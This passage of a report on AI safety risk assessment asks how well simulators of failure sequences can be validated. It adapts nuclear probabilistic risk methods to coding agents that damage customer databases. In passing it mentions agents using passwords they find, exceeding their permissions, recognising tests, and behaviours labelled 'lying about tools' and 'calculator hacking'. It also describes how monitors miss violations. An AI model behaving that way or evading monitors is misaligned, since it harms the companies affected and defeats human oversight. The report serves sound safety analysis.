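Evidence from outside the simulator would reduce the error in the total. If the company measures the human response in unannounced drills, that estimate no longer shares the simulator's error. If the first two steps still share an error that is typically a factor of 3, and the last step has an independent error of the same size, the total is typically off by a factor of about 12 instead of 27. A shared cause can also push two steps in opposite directions, so that their errors partly cancel, but an analyst who has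 not validated the simulator has no reason to expect that.

### Failures too rare to appear

Some failures are so rare that even an accurate simulator would probably not produce them. If a failure has a probability of one in 10 million per run, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million runs is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

An analyst who does a million runs has a more than 90% chance of never seeing the failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the analyst would need about 30 million runs.

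A million simulated runs without a failure put a 95% upper limit of about 3 in a million on the failure rate, but only for the simulated conditions. If the simulation never includes an outage of the company's login service, the runs provide no evidence about how agents behave during one.

He and colleagues note that failure rates for aircraft and self-driving cars are often so low that plain sampling would need an impractical number of runs. They cite a threshold of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below that would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

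One remedy they mention is importance sampling, in which analysts simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then scale the result down. Suppose one task in 10,000 happens during a login outage, and the agent does damage in one in 1,000 of those tasks. Plain sampling would produce damage about once in 10 million runs. If the analyst starts every run during an outage, 10,000 runs would produce about ten cases of damage, and dividing the damage rate in those runs by 10,000 gives the correct overall rate.

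This saves a great deal of computing, but it makes the estimate more dependent on the simulator. The analyst has to know beforehand that outages are dangerous, and a different route to the same damage could go unnoticed. The result also depends entirely on how well the simulator represents an outage, which may be the part with the least real data behind it. Siu argues more broadly that when analysts search for failures by running a simulation, most of the total risk may come from events that the simulation rarely or never samples, or that the analysts left out as too unlikely.

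### The chance that the simulator is wrong

A very low risk number can be smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the probability of a catastrophe X as:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a probability of one in 1,000. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

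Ord and colleagues think that a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is rather optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Retractions are only a loose guide to simulators, but a simulator that nobody has compared with reality is presumably more likely to be seriously flawed than a published paper is to be retracted.

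The formula also shows that extra runs may barely lower the estimated risk. Suppose the failure rate is 3 in a million if the simulator is adequate and one in 1,000 if it is not, and there is a 10% chance that it is not. The overall probability of failure is then about 103 in a million, of which 100 come from doubt about the simulator. Going from a million clean runs to 100 million would lower the total by less than 3%.

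Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a simulator raises an extremely low risk estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. At an estimate of 10%, doubt could lower the risk as easily as raise it, since the simulator may be wrong in either direction. A more serious problem with the formula is that its answer depends almost entirely on two guesses, 10% and one in 1,000. This makes it a poor way to arrive at a better number, though it still gives good reason to reject a claim of 3 in a million.

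An argument can fail because its theory, model or calculations are wrong. Ord and colleagues give examples of calculation errors that stayed hidden for years. One was a bug in a standard Java search routine, which went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very large lists. A similar bug in a simulator could easily go unnoticed in ordinary runs and appear only in the unusual branches that a risk analyst cares about.

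### Missing mechanisms

Siu warns that a model built from mechanisms will underestimate the risk unless it covers every important one. Besides the worker who stepped on a gas line, Siu describes a diver who was inspecting a shut-down reactor's piping from a pump house it shared with a running sister unit. When the operators lost contact with the diver, they shut down the running reactor. A model would include this event only if an analyst had thought to link the diver's communications to the other reactor.

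Siu's example of an evacuation model is closer to the human side of an AI failure. The model simulates traffic around a nuclear plant to judge whether emergency plans are acceptable. It varies the average speed with the weather, but it does not explicitly include crashes or drivers who ignore directions and drive against traffic. More runs would improve the estimate of how rain affects the evacuation, but they would not show what happens when a road is blocked.

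Omissions can also make the risk look too high if the simulator leaves out a way to recover. When the Davis-Besse plant lost its feedwater in 1985, the operators chose not to start the emergency cooling that their procedures called for, partly because they believed, correctly, that they could restore a backup water supply in time. A simulator that treated every departure from procedure as a failure would have wrongly counted this decision as one. Siu's warning is therefore most convincing for models that include the planned safeguards in detail but leave out unplanned ways to fail, which is probably the usual case.

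Statistics on past events have an advantage here because they include failures whose causes nobody had foreseen. If agents at a company have damaged databases four times, the count includes all four, whatever the reason. A simulator can produce only the kinds of damage its parts make possible. Siu adds that analysts who model mechanisms may be tempted to assume that repairs work completely. Once the company in the invented tree removes passwords from its configuration files, the simulated rate for that route falls to zero, even though agents may still find passwords in chat messages or old backups.

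The NRC accepts that analysis cannot deal with unknown failure mechanisms, and relies on layers of defence, safety margins and monitoring instead. It also suggests that when analysts decide which accident sequences to leave out of a PRA, they should normally set the joint probability of all the human errors in a sequence no lower than one in 100,000. One reason is that the separate error estimates do not include the chance that an operator falls ill during the accident. If three engineers each miss an alert with probability 0.01, treating their misses as independent gives a joint probability of one in a million, which the limit raises tenfold.

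### Inputs outside the valid range

Like RELAP5's closures, the smaller models inside any simulator hold only within certain limits. Siu points out that analysts who admit they know little about an input will give it a wide range of values, some of which may fall outside those limits. For example, a company may have measured its monitor's miss rate on sessions of up to 50 commands, while the driver samples sessions of up to 2,000. The simulator will still return a miss rate for sessions longer than 50 commands, but that rate is an extrapolation.

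Combinations of inputs can be impossible even when each value is reasonable. Siu's example is a plant model that takes heat transfer and friction as separate inputs. Both depend on the properties of the same fluid, so drawing them independently can produce a fluid that could not exist. In the AI tree, the equivalent would be a night when 300 alerts arrive and the engineer still answers each within two minutes. The simulated company would then survive its worst nights only because the inputs were impossible. Siu advises reviewers to check whether a dynamic PRA detects values outside the limits, and suspects that researchers have spent little time on how inputs depend on each other.

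### Detail and apparent precision

A detailed simulation looks more accurate than a simple one but may be less accurate. Siu lists avoiding an "unwarranted aura of high precision and accuracy" among the challenges for dynamic PRA. The banking agent's average risk score was reported as 954,231, although it was calculated from values that experts had assigned. Animations can have the same effect. Siu notes that a video of a flood reaching a plant makes a strong impression, while a worker who forgets to reset a system after a test is hard to film and may matter more. A fluent transcript of a simulated accident involving an AI agent could impress readers as the flood video does.

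Each added detail also needs an input, and each input brings its own error. Suppose an analyst splits each of the three steps in the invented tree into two. If every new step is off by an independent factor of 3, the typical total error rises from a factor of 6.7 to about 15. The split improves the estimate only if the typical error in each smaller step is below a factor of about 2.2. That may well happen if, for instance, the analyst splits "monitor misses it" into "monitor is down", which the company can look up, and "monitor reads the command but raises no alert", which it can test.

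Modeling some parts of a system in more detail than others also causes problems. Siu describes an early study that combined a model of the operating crew with a highly simplified model of the plant. The simulated plant sometimes behaved in ways that did not match the crew's procedures, because engineers had written those procedures using more realistic models. An AI simulation that pairs a real agent with a crude imitation of the company around it could have the same problem.

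### Safeguards tuned to the simulator

Developers will want to use a simulator to improve their safeguards as well as to measure the risk. This biases the risk estimate, because the changes that look best in the simulator tend to include those whose benefits it overestimates. Planners that search a world model similarly tend to choose plans whose results the model overestimates. Wang and colleagues add that a system trained on simulated experience can keep the simulator's biases even after it stops using the simulator.

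Suppose engineers try 20 settings for the monitor in the invented tree, all of which would actually miss 10% of violations. The simulator's estimate for each setting is independently wrong, typically by a factor of 1.5. The setting that looks best will then seem to miss about 4.7%. This lowers the estimated rate of damage from 0.4 events a year to about 0.19, while the true rate stays at 0.4. Running the chosen setting again would reveal the error if it came from too few runs, but if it came from the simulator, the second test would give the same low estimate.

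A language model that imitates a database may word every successful login the same way. A monitor tuned on those responses could learn to look for that wording and catch nearly every simulated violation, but miss many real ones because the real database words its responses differently.

### Comparing two designs

Defenders of simulation can reply that most decisions need a comparison of risks rather than an absolute number. The NRC distinguishes between using a PRA to judge how modifying a plant changes its risk and using it to estimate the plant's overall risk. Siu says that knowing which scenarios and mechanisms contribute most to the risk is at least as important as the final risk number.

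The reply is correct when the simulator's error is the same for both designs. Let k be the true rate divided by the simulated rate for each design. Then:

true A / true B = (simulated A / simulated B) × (k_A / k_B)

If k_A equals k_B, the errors cancel. Suppose the company in the invented tree compares its present monitor, A, with a language-model monitor, B, that misses 5% of simulated violations instead of 10%:

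| Damaging events a year | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| True, if all three probabilities are 3 times too low for both | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| True, if the simulator is right about A's miss rate only | 3.6 | 5.4 |

In the second row, B still halves the risk, although both absolute numbers are 27 times too low. In the third row, the ranking reverses because the simulated rates differ by a factor of 2 but the errors differ by a factor of 3. The errors might differ because monitor A checks commands against a fixed list of forbidden ones, which works the same way in a simulation as in real use, while monitor B relies on how suspicious the agent's messages sound, which the simulator exaggerates.

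Even a common error can affect some decisions. In the simulation, B prevents 0.2 events a year, but under the assumptions of the second row it would prevent 5.4. A company might reasonably pay for the second improvement but not the first. Missing mechanisms can also change the ratio. If an overlooked route adds one event a year to both simulated rates, B reduces the risk from 1.4 to 1.2 events a year, or by 14% instead of 50%.

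It is most plausible that a simulator makes the same error for both designs when they differ in something it represents well, such as two versions of a permission rule, because a sandbox can run the real rule. This is least plausible when the designs depend on different behaviours or involve different AI models. Even with the same model and replayed traffic, OpenAI's deployment simulation came within 5% of the real rate for lying about tools but was 21 times too low for calculator hacking. A team using those forecasts to decide which of the two to work on would have seriously underestimated the importance of calculator hacking.

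Pessimistic assumptions do not make a comparison between designs reliable either, because they can hide some contributors to the risk, as the NRC warns. If the company has no data on its engineers and assumes that damage always occurs before they respond, the invented tree gives 2 events a year, safely above the simulated 0.4. But hiring a faster response team would then appear to have no benefit, because the assumed probability of damage before a response stays at 1 however fast the team is.

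## What can be done with dynamic event trees before a simulator is validated?

An analyst with an unvalidated simulator can still use a dynamic event tree to find accident sequences and weak safeguards, because engineers can check each finding separately. The total probability of damage is harder to defend. Analysts can publish it with a wide uncertainty range, replace the simulated probabilities with expert judgement, or look for guarantees that rule out some accidents. Validating the simulator would still take a test programme, and nobody appears to have set one up for AI failure sequences.

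### Finding sequences and withholding the total

An analyst can publish the sequences that end in damage, and the safeguards that failed in each, without publishing the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the tree for the coding agent has a branch in which the monitor raises an alert, but the alert goes to an engineer who has left the company. The company can find out in a few minutes whether this fault is real by looking up where its alerts go, and it doesn't need to know whether agents misuse passwords in 2% of cases or 6%.

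Siu considers such insights at least as important as the final number. Siu also notes that cruder models may treat a pump that stops early as if it had never run, although a few hours of cooling would give the crew more time. Siu calls this a "game over" assumption and warns that its results might discourage contingency planning. Similarly, a monitor that crashes after ten minutes may already have raised the alert that was needed.

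However, a company cannot rank the sequences by likelihood without probabilities. The tree for the leak outside containment had 26,000 distinct sequences, which is more than any company could work through, so managers have to choose among them. If they receive no estimate of likelihood, they will probably make up their own. They may also assume the list is complete.

Ranking sequences requires less accuracy than adding up their estimates. If each estimate may be wrong by a factor of up to 3 in either direction, the order of two sequences is reliable when their estimates differ by more than a factor of 9. But if a sequence has three steps, each with an error of that size, its estimate may be off by a factor of 27, so two such estimates would have to differ by more than a factor of 729. Analysts could instead sort sequences by the number of separate failures each one needs. A sequence in which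 a single missed alert leads to lost records deserves attention before one that needs three unrelated failures. There is no similar remedy for missing sequences, so analysts should present the list as a set of known problems, not as evidence that there are no others.

### Publishing a number with its full uncertainty

A company that has to decide whether agents may work near customer data at all may want a total. Lin (2020) points out that the classical way of using risk estimates in nuclear decisions ignores whether the simulation is adequate, including its model-form and scaling errors. Probabilistic Validation, a method from the University of Illinois, tries to include these errors in the risk number. As Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describe it, the method is for simulators with too few measurements for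 ordinary validation. Its 14 steps come down to this:

1. Analysts list everything that could affect the prediction. They quantify the important factors and leave the rest at default values.
2. They vary the inputs one at a time, set aside those that hardly matter, and study the others more closely.
3. As in RAVEN's hybrid trees, they draw values for the poorly known inputs first and chance events second, so each set of inputs produces one distribution of results.
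4. They take the outermost distributions as the edges of a band, known as a probability box.
5. They widen the band to allow for numerical and model-form errors, update it with any measurements, and combine it with the bands from rival models.
6. They feed the band into the PRA and compare the resulting risk with a limit set beforehand.
7. If the risk is not safely within the limit, they rank the sources of uncertainty and collect data on the largest.

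As an invented example, suppose engineers' response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean somewhere between 10 and 20 minutes. The chance that a response takes longer than 15 minutes is then between 22% and 47%. If the simulator may also be wrong by up to 5 minutes in either direction, the range widens to 14–61%.

Analysts need a basis for those 5 minutes. According to *Probabilistic Validation Theoretical Foundation*, a 2023 paper from the same group, they can calculate the model-form error from the area between the simulated and measured distributions, provided that the measurements cover the intended use. For a simulator without such measurements, the paper contained only a placeholder and recommended updating the band with whatever data existed. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026) report in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical,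 and AI-Driven Approaches* that they have since combined several candidate models in a Bayesian network to estimate this error. AI analysts would need this step most, but it is also the newest, and the detailed account was still under review at a journal in July 2026.

Under the acceptance rule, a prediction passes if the whole uncertainty range for the risk lies below the limit, however wide the range is. If the limit falls inside the range, analysts may collect more data. If the whole range lies above the limit, they look for a bias or change the design. In the invented AI tree, if each of the three probabilities could be wrong by up to a factor of 3, the risk ranges from 0.015 to 10.8 damaging events a year. With a limit of one event a year, the company could not accept the prediction, but it would know that it needed better data.

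Nuclear analysts can take their limit from the NRC's guidelines. For AI, Touzet and colleagues leave the tolerable level of risk to policymakers, so a company using the rule today would often have to set its own limit.

### The fire model and the AI fire watch

The Illinois group first applied the method to a simulator of fires in nuclear plants. They calculated how uncertainty about the fire affected the risk of core damage, compared that risk with a limit, and ranked the sources of uncertainty. Because the plant's risk model was hypothetical, the case shows that analysts can carry out the steps, but not that a prediction they accept will be right.

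In *Evaluation of Automation Trustworthiness in Nuclear Power Plants*, Khalid, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) extended the method to an AI-based fire watch. A fire watch is normally a person who looks out for fire in a room, but here a neural network examines camera images. The simulated sequence goes from the fire to the people and back:

1. A fire simulator computes heat and smoke, and a virtual-reality program turns them into images.
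2. The network detects the fire after some delay or misses it.
3. A control-room operator sends someone to look, and calls the fire brigade if that person cannot put the fire out. Heat and poor visibility can make mistakes more likely.
4. The fire simulator runs again with the fire suppressed from the calculated time, to find out whether an electrical cable still overheats.

This is a useful precedent because the tree includes an AI component, the people who respond, the time they have and the damage. But the network was trained on 10,000 images of 200 simulated scenarios, and the simulator also supplied the labels. Its validation accuracy of about 98.5% measures how well it recognises fires in virtual reality. In a real plant, steam or a welder's torch might cause it to misclassify an image. Khalid and colleagues say that real experimental data are always preferable, but that images matching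 the scenarios of interest can be hard to find.

A fire detector also has a much narrower task than a coding agent. The group's later work on AI for predictive maintenance is somewhat broader because it includes how much operators trust the AI, but it had produced no quantitative risk results by July 2026.

### Uncertainties nobody has identified

Probabilistic Validation cannot count an uncertainty that nobody has identified, unless its effects show up in the data. Bui and colleagues accept a prediction only if the analysts have properly accounted for all important sources of uncertainty, but analysts cannot confirm that they have. *Probabilistic Validation Theoretical Foundation* acknowledges that the completeness of a model's assumptions is difficult to address, and that the results depend on the factors left at default values. Updating with data helps a little. If engineers take 40 minutes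 in drills, the band moves even if nobody knows why they are slow, but data from drills held on weekday mornings will not include problems that arise at night.

Ferson (2008), in *Validation of imprecise probabilistic models*, distinguishes a prediction's precision, measured by the width of its band, from its accuracy, which validation measures against evidence. A narrow band can therefore be in entirely the wrong place. Established nuclear practice also makes this distinction. *The role of verification & validation process in best estimate plus uncertainty* requires realistic calculations with quantified uncertainty to use fully verified and validated codes, so the uncertainty analysis adds to validation and does not replace it.

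The acceptance rule also inadvertently favors teams that search less thoroughly for sources of uncertainty. Each source they overlook tends to narrow the band, which makes them more likely to pass.

Rejections are more reliable than acceptances for the same reason. If the known uncertainties already put the risk over the limit, adding unknown ones is unlikely to bring it back under. The company in the invented tree can safely conclude that it has not shown its risk to be below one event a year. To conclude that it has, it would need measurements or a very large margin.

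Analysts can also limit how much the simulator counts. Bui and colleagues' 2026 paper does this for two emergency diesel generators. In industry data, about 1.38% of generator failures disable both machines. The simulation gave only 0.23% for failures caused by one type of pipe coupling, which accounted for one of the 52 recorded failures. The combined figure is:

(1 × 0.0023 + 51 × 0.0138) / 52 ≈ 0.0136

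Even a large error in the simulated 0.23% would barely change the result. An AI company could limit its reliance on a simulator in the same way if it had a record of past failures. Without one, the result would depend entirely on the simulator.

### Replacing simulated probabilities with expert judgement

In structured expert judgement, several experts estimate each probability separately and give a range as well as a best guess. The organisers also ask them test questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well. For example, if an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 should contain the true value. If only ten do, the ranges are far too narrow.

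Experts can take into account what a simulator leaves out, such as a manager who has to approve every password change. Nuclear engineers have always relied on expert judgement too. Heitz, Courtois and Voldoire, of EDF and the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, write that validating numerical results for safety margins still relies strongly on such judgement.

Experts who estimate probabilities well on test questions about routine events may do badly on accidents none of them has seen. Five experts who have read the same incident reports may in effect be giving one opinion. A dynamic tree also needs probabilities for very specific states, such as an agent that has just seen an error message while four alerts are open and eight minutes have passed. No panel could provide those for thousands of branches, so the analyst would have to merge most of the states and would be left with an ordinary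 event tree.

It may be better to ask experts how many times higher or lower the real rate would be than the simulated one. OpenAI has published simulated and measured rates for ChatGPT, which already provide some test questions of this kind. A panel that had not seen the results and expected every forecast to be within a factor of two would have been badly wrong about calculator hacking. Suppose a better panel thinks the true rate in the invented tree is between half and 20 times the simulated 0.4 events a year. That range, 0.2 to 8, still includes the limit of one event a year. It therefore doesn't settle whether the true rate exceeds the limit, but it has at least some connection to a record of past errors.

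Touzet and colleagues list scaling up calibrated expert judgement among the priorities for future research. For now, such judgement is best suited to a few important branches.

### Guarantees that need no simulator

The remaining option is to make some accidents impossible. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed use guarantees to rule out unacceptable events and probabilities to assess other risks. They call for research into provably safe AI models so that AI developers can do the same.

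In the database example, if the agent's account can read customer records but not change them, the probability that the agent overwrites records through that account is zero. This holds whether or not the agent recognises that it is being tested, and even after a new model replaces the old one.

Such guarantees are a long way off for the AI models themselves. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to developers fitting huge numbers of parameters to data instead of assembling parts that people designed and understand. Guarantees about the surrounding software are available now, but they depend on a correct description of that software. A proof that an agent cannot leave an isolated network would have given little assurance in Anthropic's misconfigured test environment, which was not isolated. A read-only account also prevents useful work if the agent's job is to update records.

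Engineers can check assumptions about software more easily than predictions about an agent. They can also use guarantees to limit the harm an agent can do instead of its behaviour. For example, if no agent account can delete the backups, a branch that used to end in lost records may end in an hour's outage, and the company can test this by restoring a backup. This would not help with stolen data, because the company cannot take back what an outsider has copied, so it would still need to estimate the risk for that branch.

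### A test programme for simulators of AI failures

No published source appears to propose a full validation programme for simulators of AI failure sequences. The programme below was devised for this report and is modelled on the nuclear sequence of ranking, separate-effects tests and integral tests. It covers one use, assessing the risk that coding agents damage a company's customer database.

The company would start by having experts list the behaviours of the agent, the monitor and the engineers, and rank them by their effect on the probability of damage. Khalid and colleagues added such a ranking table for automation to their method, and OpenAI has a list of 20 behaviours for ChatGPT, but neither covers a whole sequence from an agent's first mistake to the loss of records.

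The next step is to test the highest-ranked items in isolation. For example, tests can check whether the agent uses a password it finds, whether the monitor detects this, and whether the simulated database ends up in the same state as the real one. Many tests of agents already exist, and EnvSimBench checks simulated states against recorded ones, but tests of people are much rarer. In the nuclear field, *Uncertainty-Based Validation Methodology and Experimental Analysis for External Control Room Human Performance* (Albati, Sakurahara and colleagues, 2025) makes a start by combining uncertainty analysis with experiments on work outside the control room during a fire. Bui and colleagues' 2026 paper describes experiments on a reactor simulator to measure how operators' error rates change with their trust in an AI system. A similar experiment would be needed with on-call engineers.

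In full-system tests, the agent, the monitor and the engineers would all act in a copy of the company's systems, and the engineers would not know about the exercise beforehand. AISI's cyber ranges come closest, but they have no defenders. Fairly few exercises could reveal a large error. In the invented tree, the simulator gives a probability of 0.2 that damage comes before the response. If the true probability were 0.6, the chance of damage coming first in two or fewer of ten exercises would be about 1%. Rarer steps would need many more runs, but the agent's own steps can run automatically.

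The company would also register forecasts before each release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 in ordinary chat. The forecasts should cover events that happen often enough to count. In three months, the company in the invented tree would meet about 250 situations in which an agent could exceed its permissions, and the simulator predicts that agents would do so in five of them. A count of 15 would be strong evidence that the simulator was wrong about the first step, even if no records had been lost.

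A further check is to give two independent simulators the same agent, starting state and sequence of outside events, as EPRI and Sandia did with MAAP and MELCOR. AISI's and OpenAI's conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra can't serve as this check because their scenarios differed too much. *Probabilistic Validation Theoretical Foundation* offers two ways to combine the results of rival models, either taking a band wide enough to cover all of them or weighting each result by the probability that its model is right. The paper warns that rival models may share principles or data, or have developers with the same training. Agreement between two simulators is therefore weak evidence if the same language model writes the responses in both.

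### Re-simulating documented incidents

Analysts could also start a simulator from the recorded state just before a real incident and see whether it reproduces the sequence of events. Nuclear engineers did this with Three Mile Island and Fukushima. The AI incidents of 2026 are possible cases, but as of October 2026 no one appears to have published a re-simulation meant to validate an event tree.

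AI incidents may be better recorded than the Fukushima accident, because logs can include every command an agent issued and every response it received. The analysts should set up the simulation without seeing how the incident ended, as in a blind calculation. They should then compare the simulated order and timing of events, as well as the outcome, with the record.

A successful re-simulation would show that the simulator can produce that kind of accident, but not how likely the accident is, because incident reports leave out the many similar runs in which nothing went wrong. The test set should include near misses and uneventful runs that began similarly. If the simulator produced damage in half of the uneventful cases, it would be badly wrong even if it reproduced every known incident.

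The original model also has to remain available. Running its successor from the same state would show whether the new model repeats the mistake, but it would not test the simulator against the record. The successor may also have been trained on accounts of the incident and recognise the situation.

### Repeating the tests

The company would not have to repeat everything whenever it changed its AI model. The intervals below are judgements, and experience might change them:

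| Test | When to repeat it |
|---|---|
| Ranking of behaviours | Review for each new model and after each serious incident |
| Isolated tests of the agent and monitor | Every new model version, prompt or tool |
| Isolated tests of the simulated database | When the database or the simulator changes |
| Tests of engineers | Twice a year, and when the monitor changes |
| Full-system tests | Every major new model |
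| Registered forecasts | Every release |
| Comparison of simulators | When either simulator changes, with a short rerun for each new model |
| Re-simulation of incidents | When the simulator changes or a new incident is documented |

Time may be a bigger obstacle than cost. OpenAI's deployment study covered GPT-5 and three successors within about seven months, so if a programme took a year, its results would always apply to an old model. Automated tests could finish within days, but a comparison with real use needs weeks or months of data, and the next model may be out by then.

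The company would therefore learn more about how well its simulator predicts new models than about any one model, but this evidence would accumulate slowly. If the simulator's forecasts for five models in a row were all within a factor of 3, the chance of a larger error for the sixth could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence and assuming the releases are independent and comparable.
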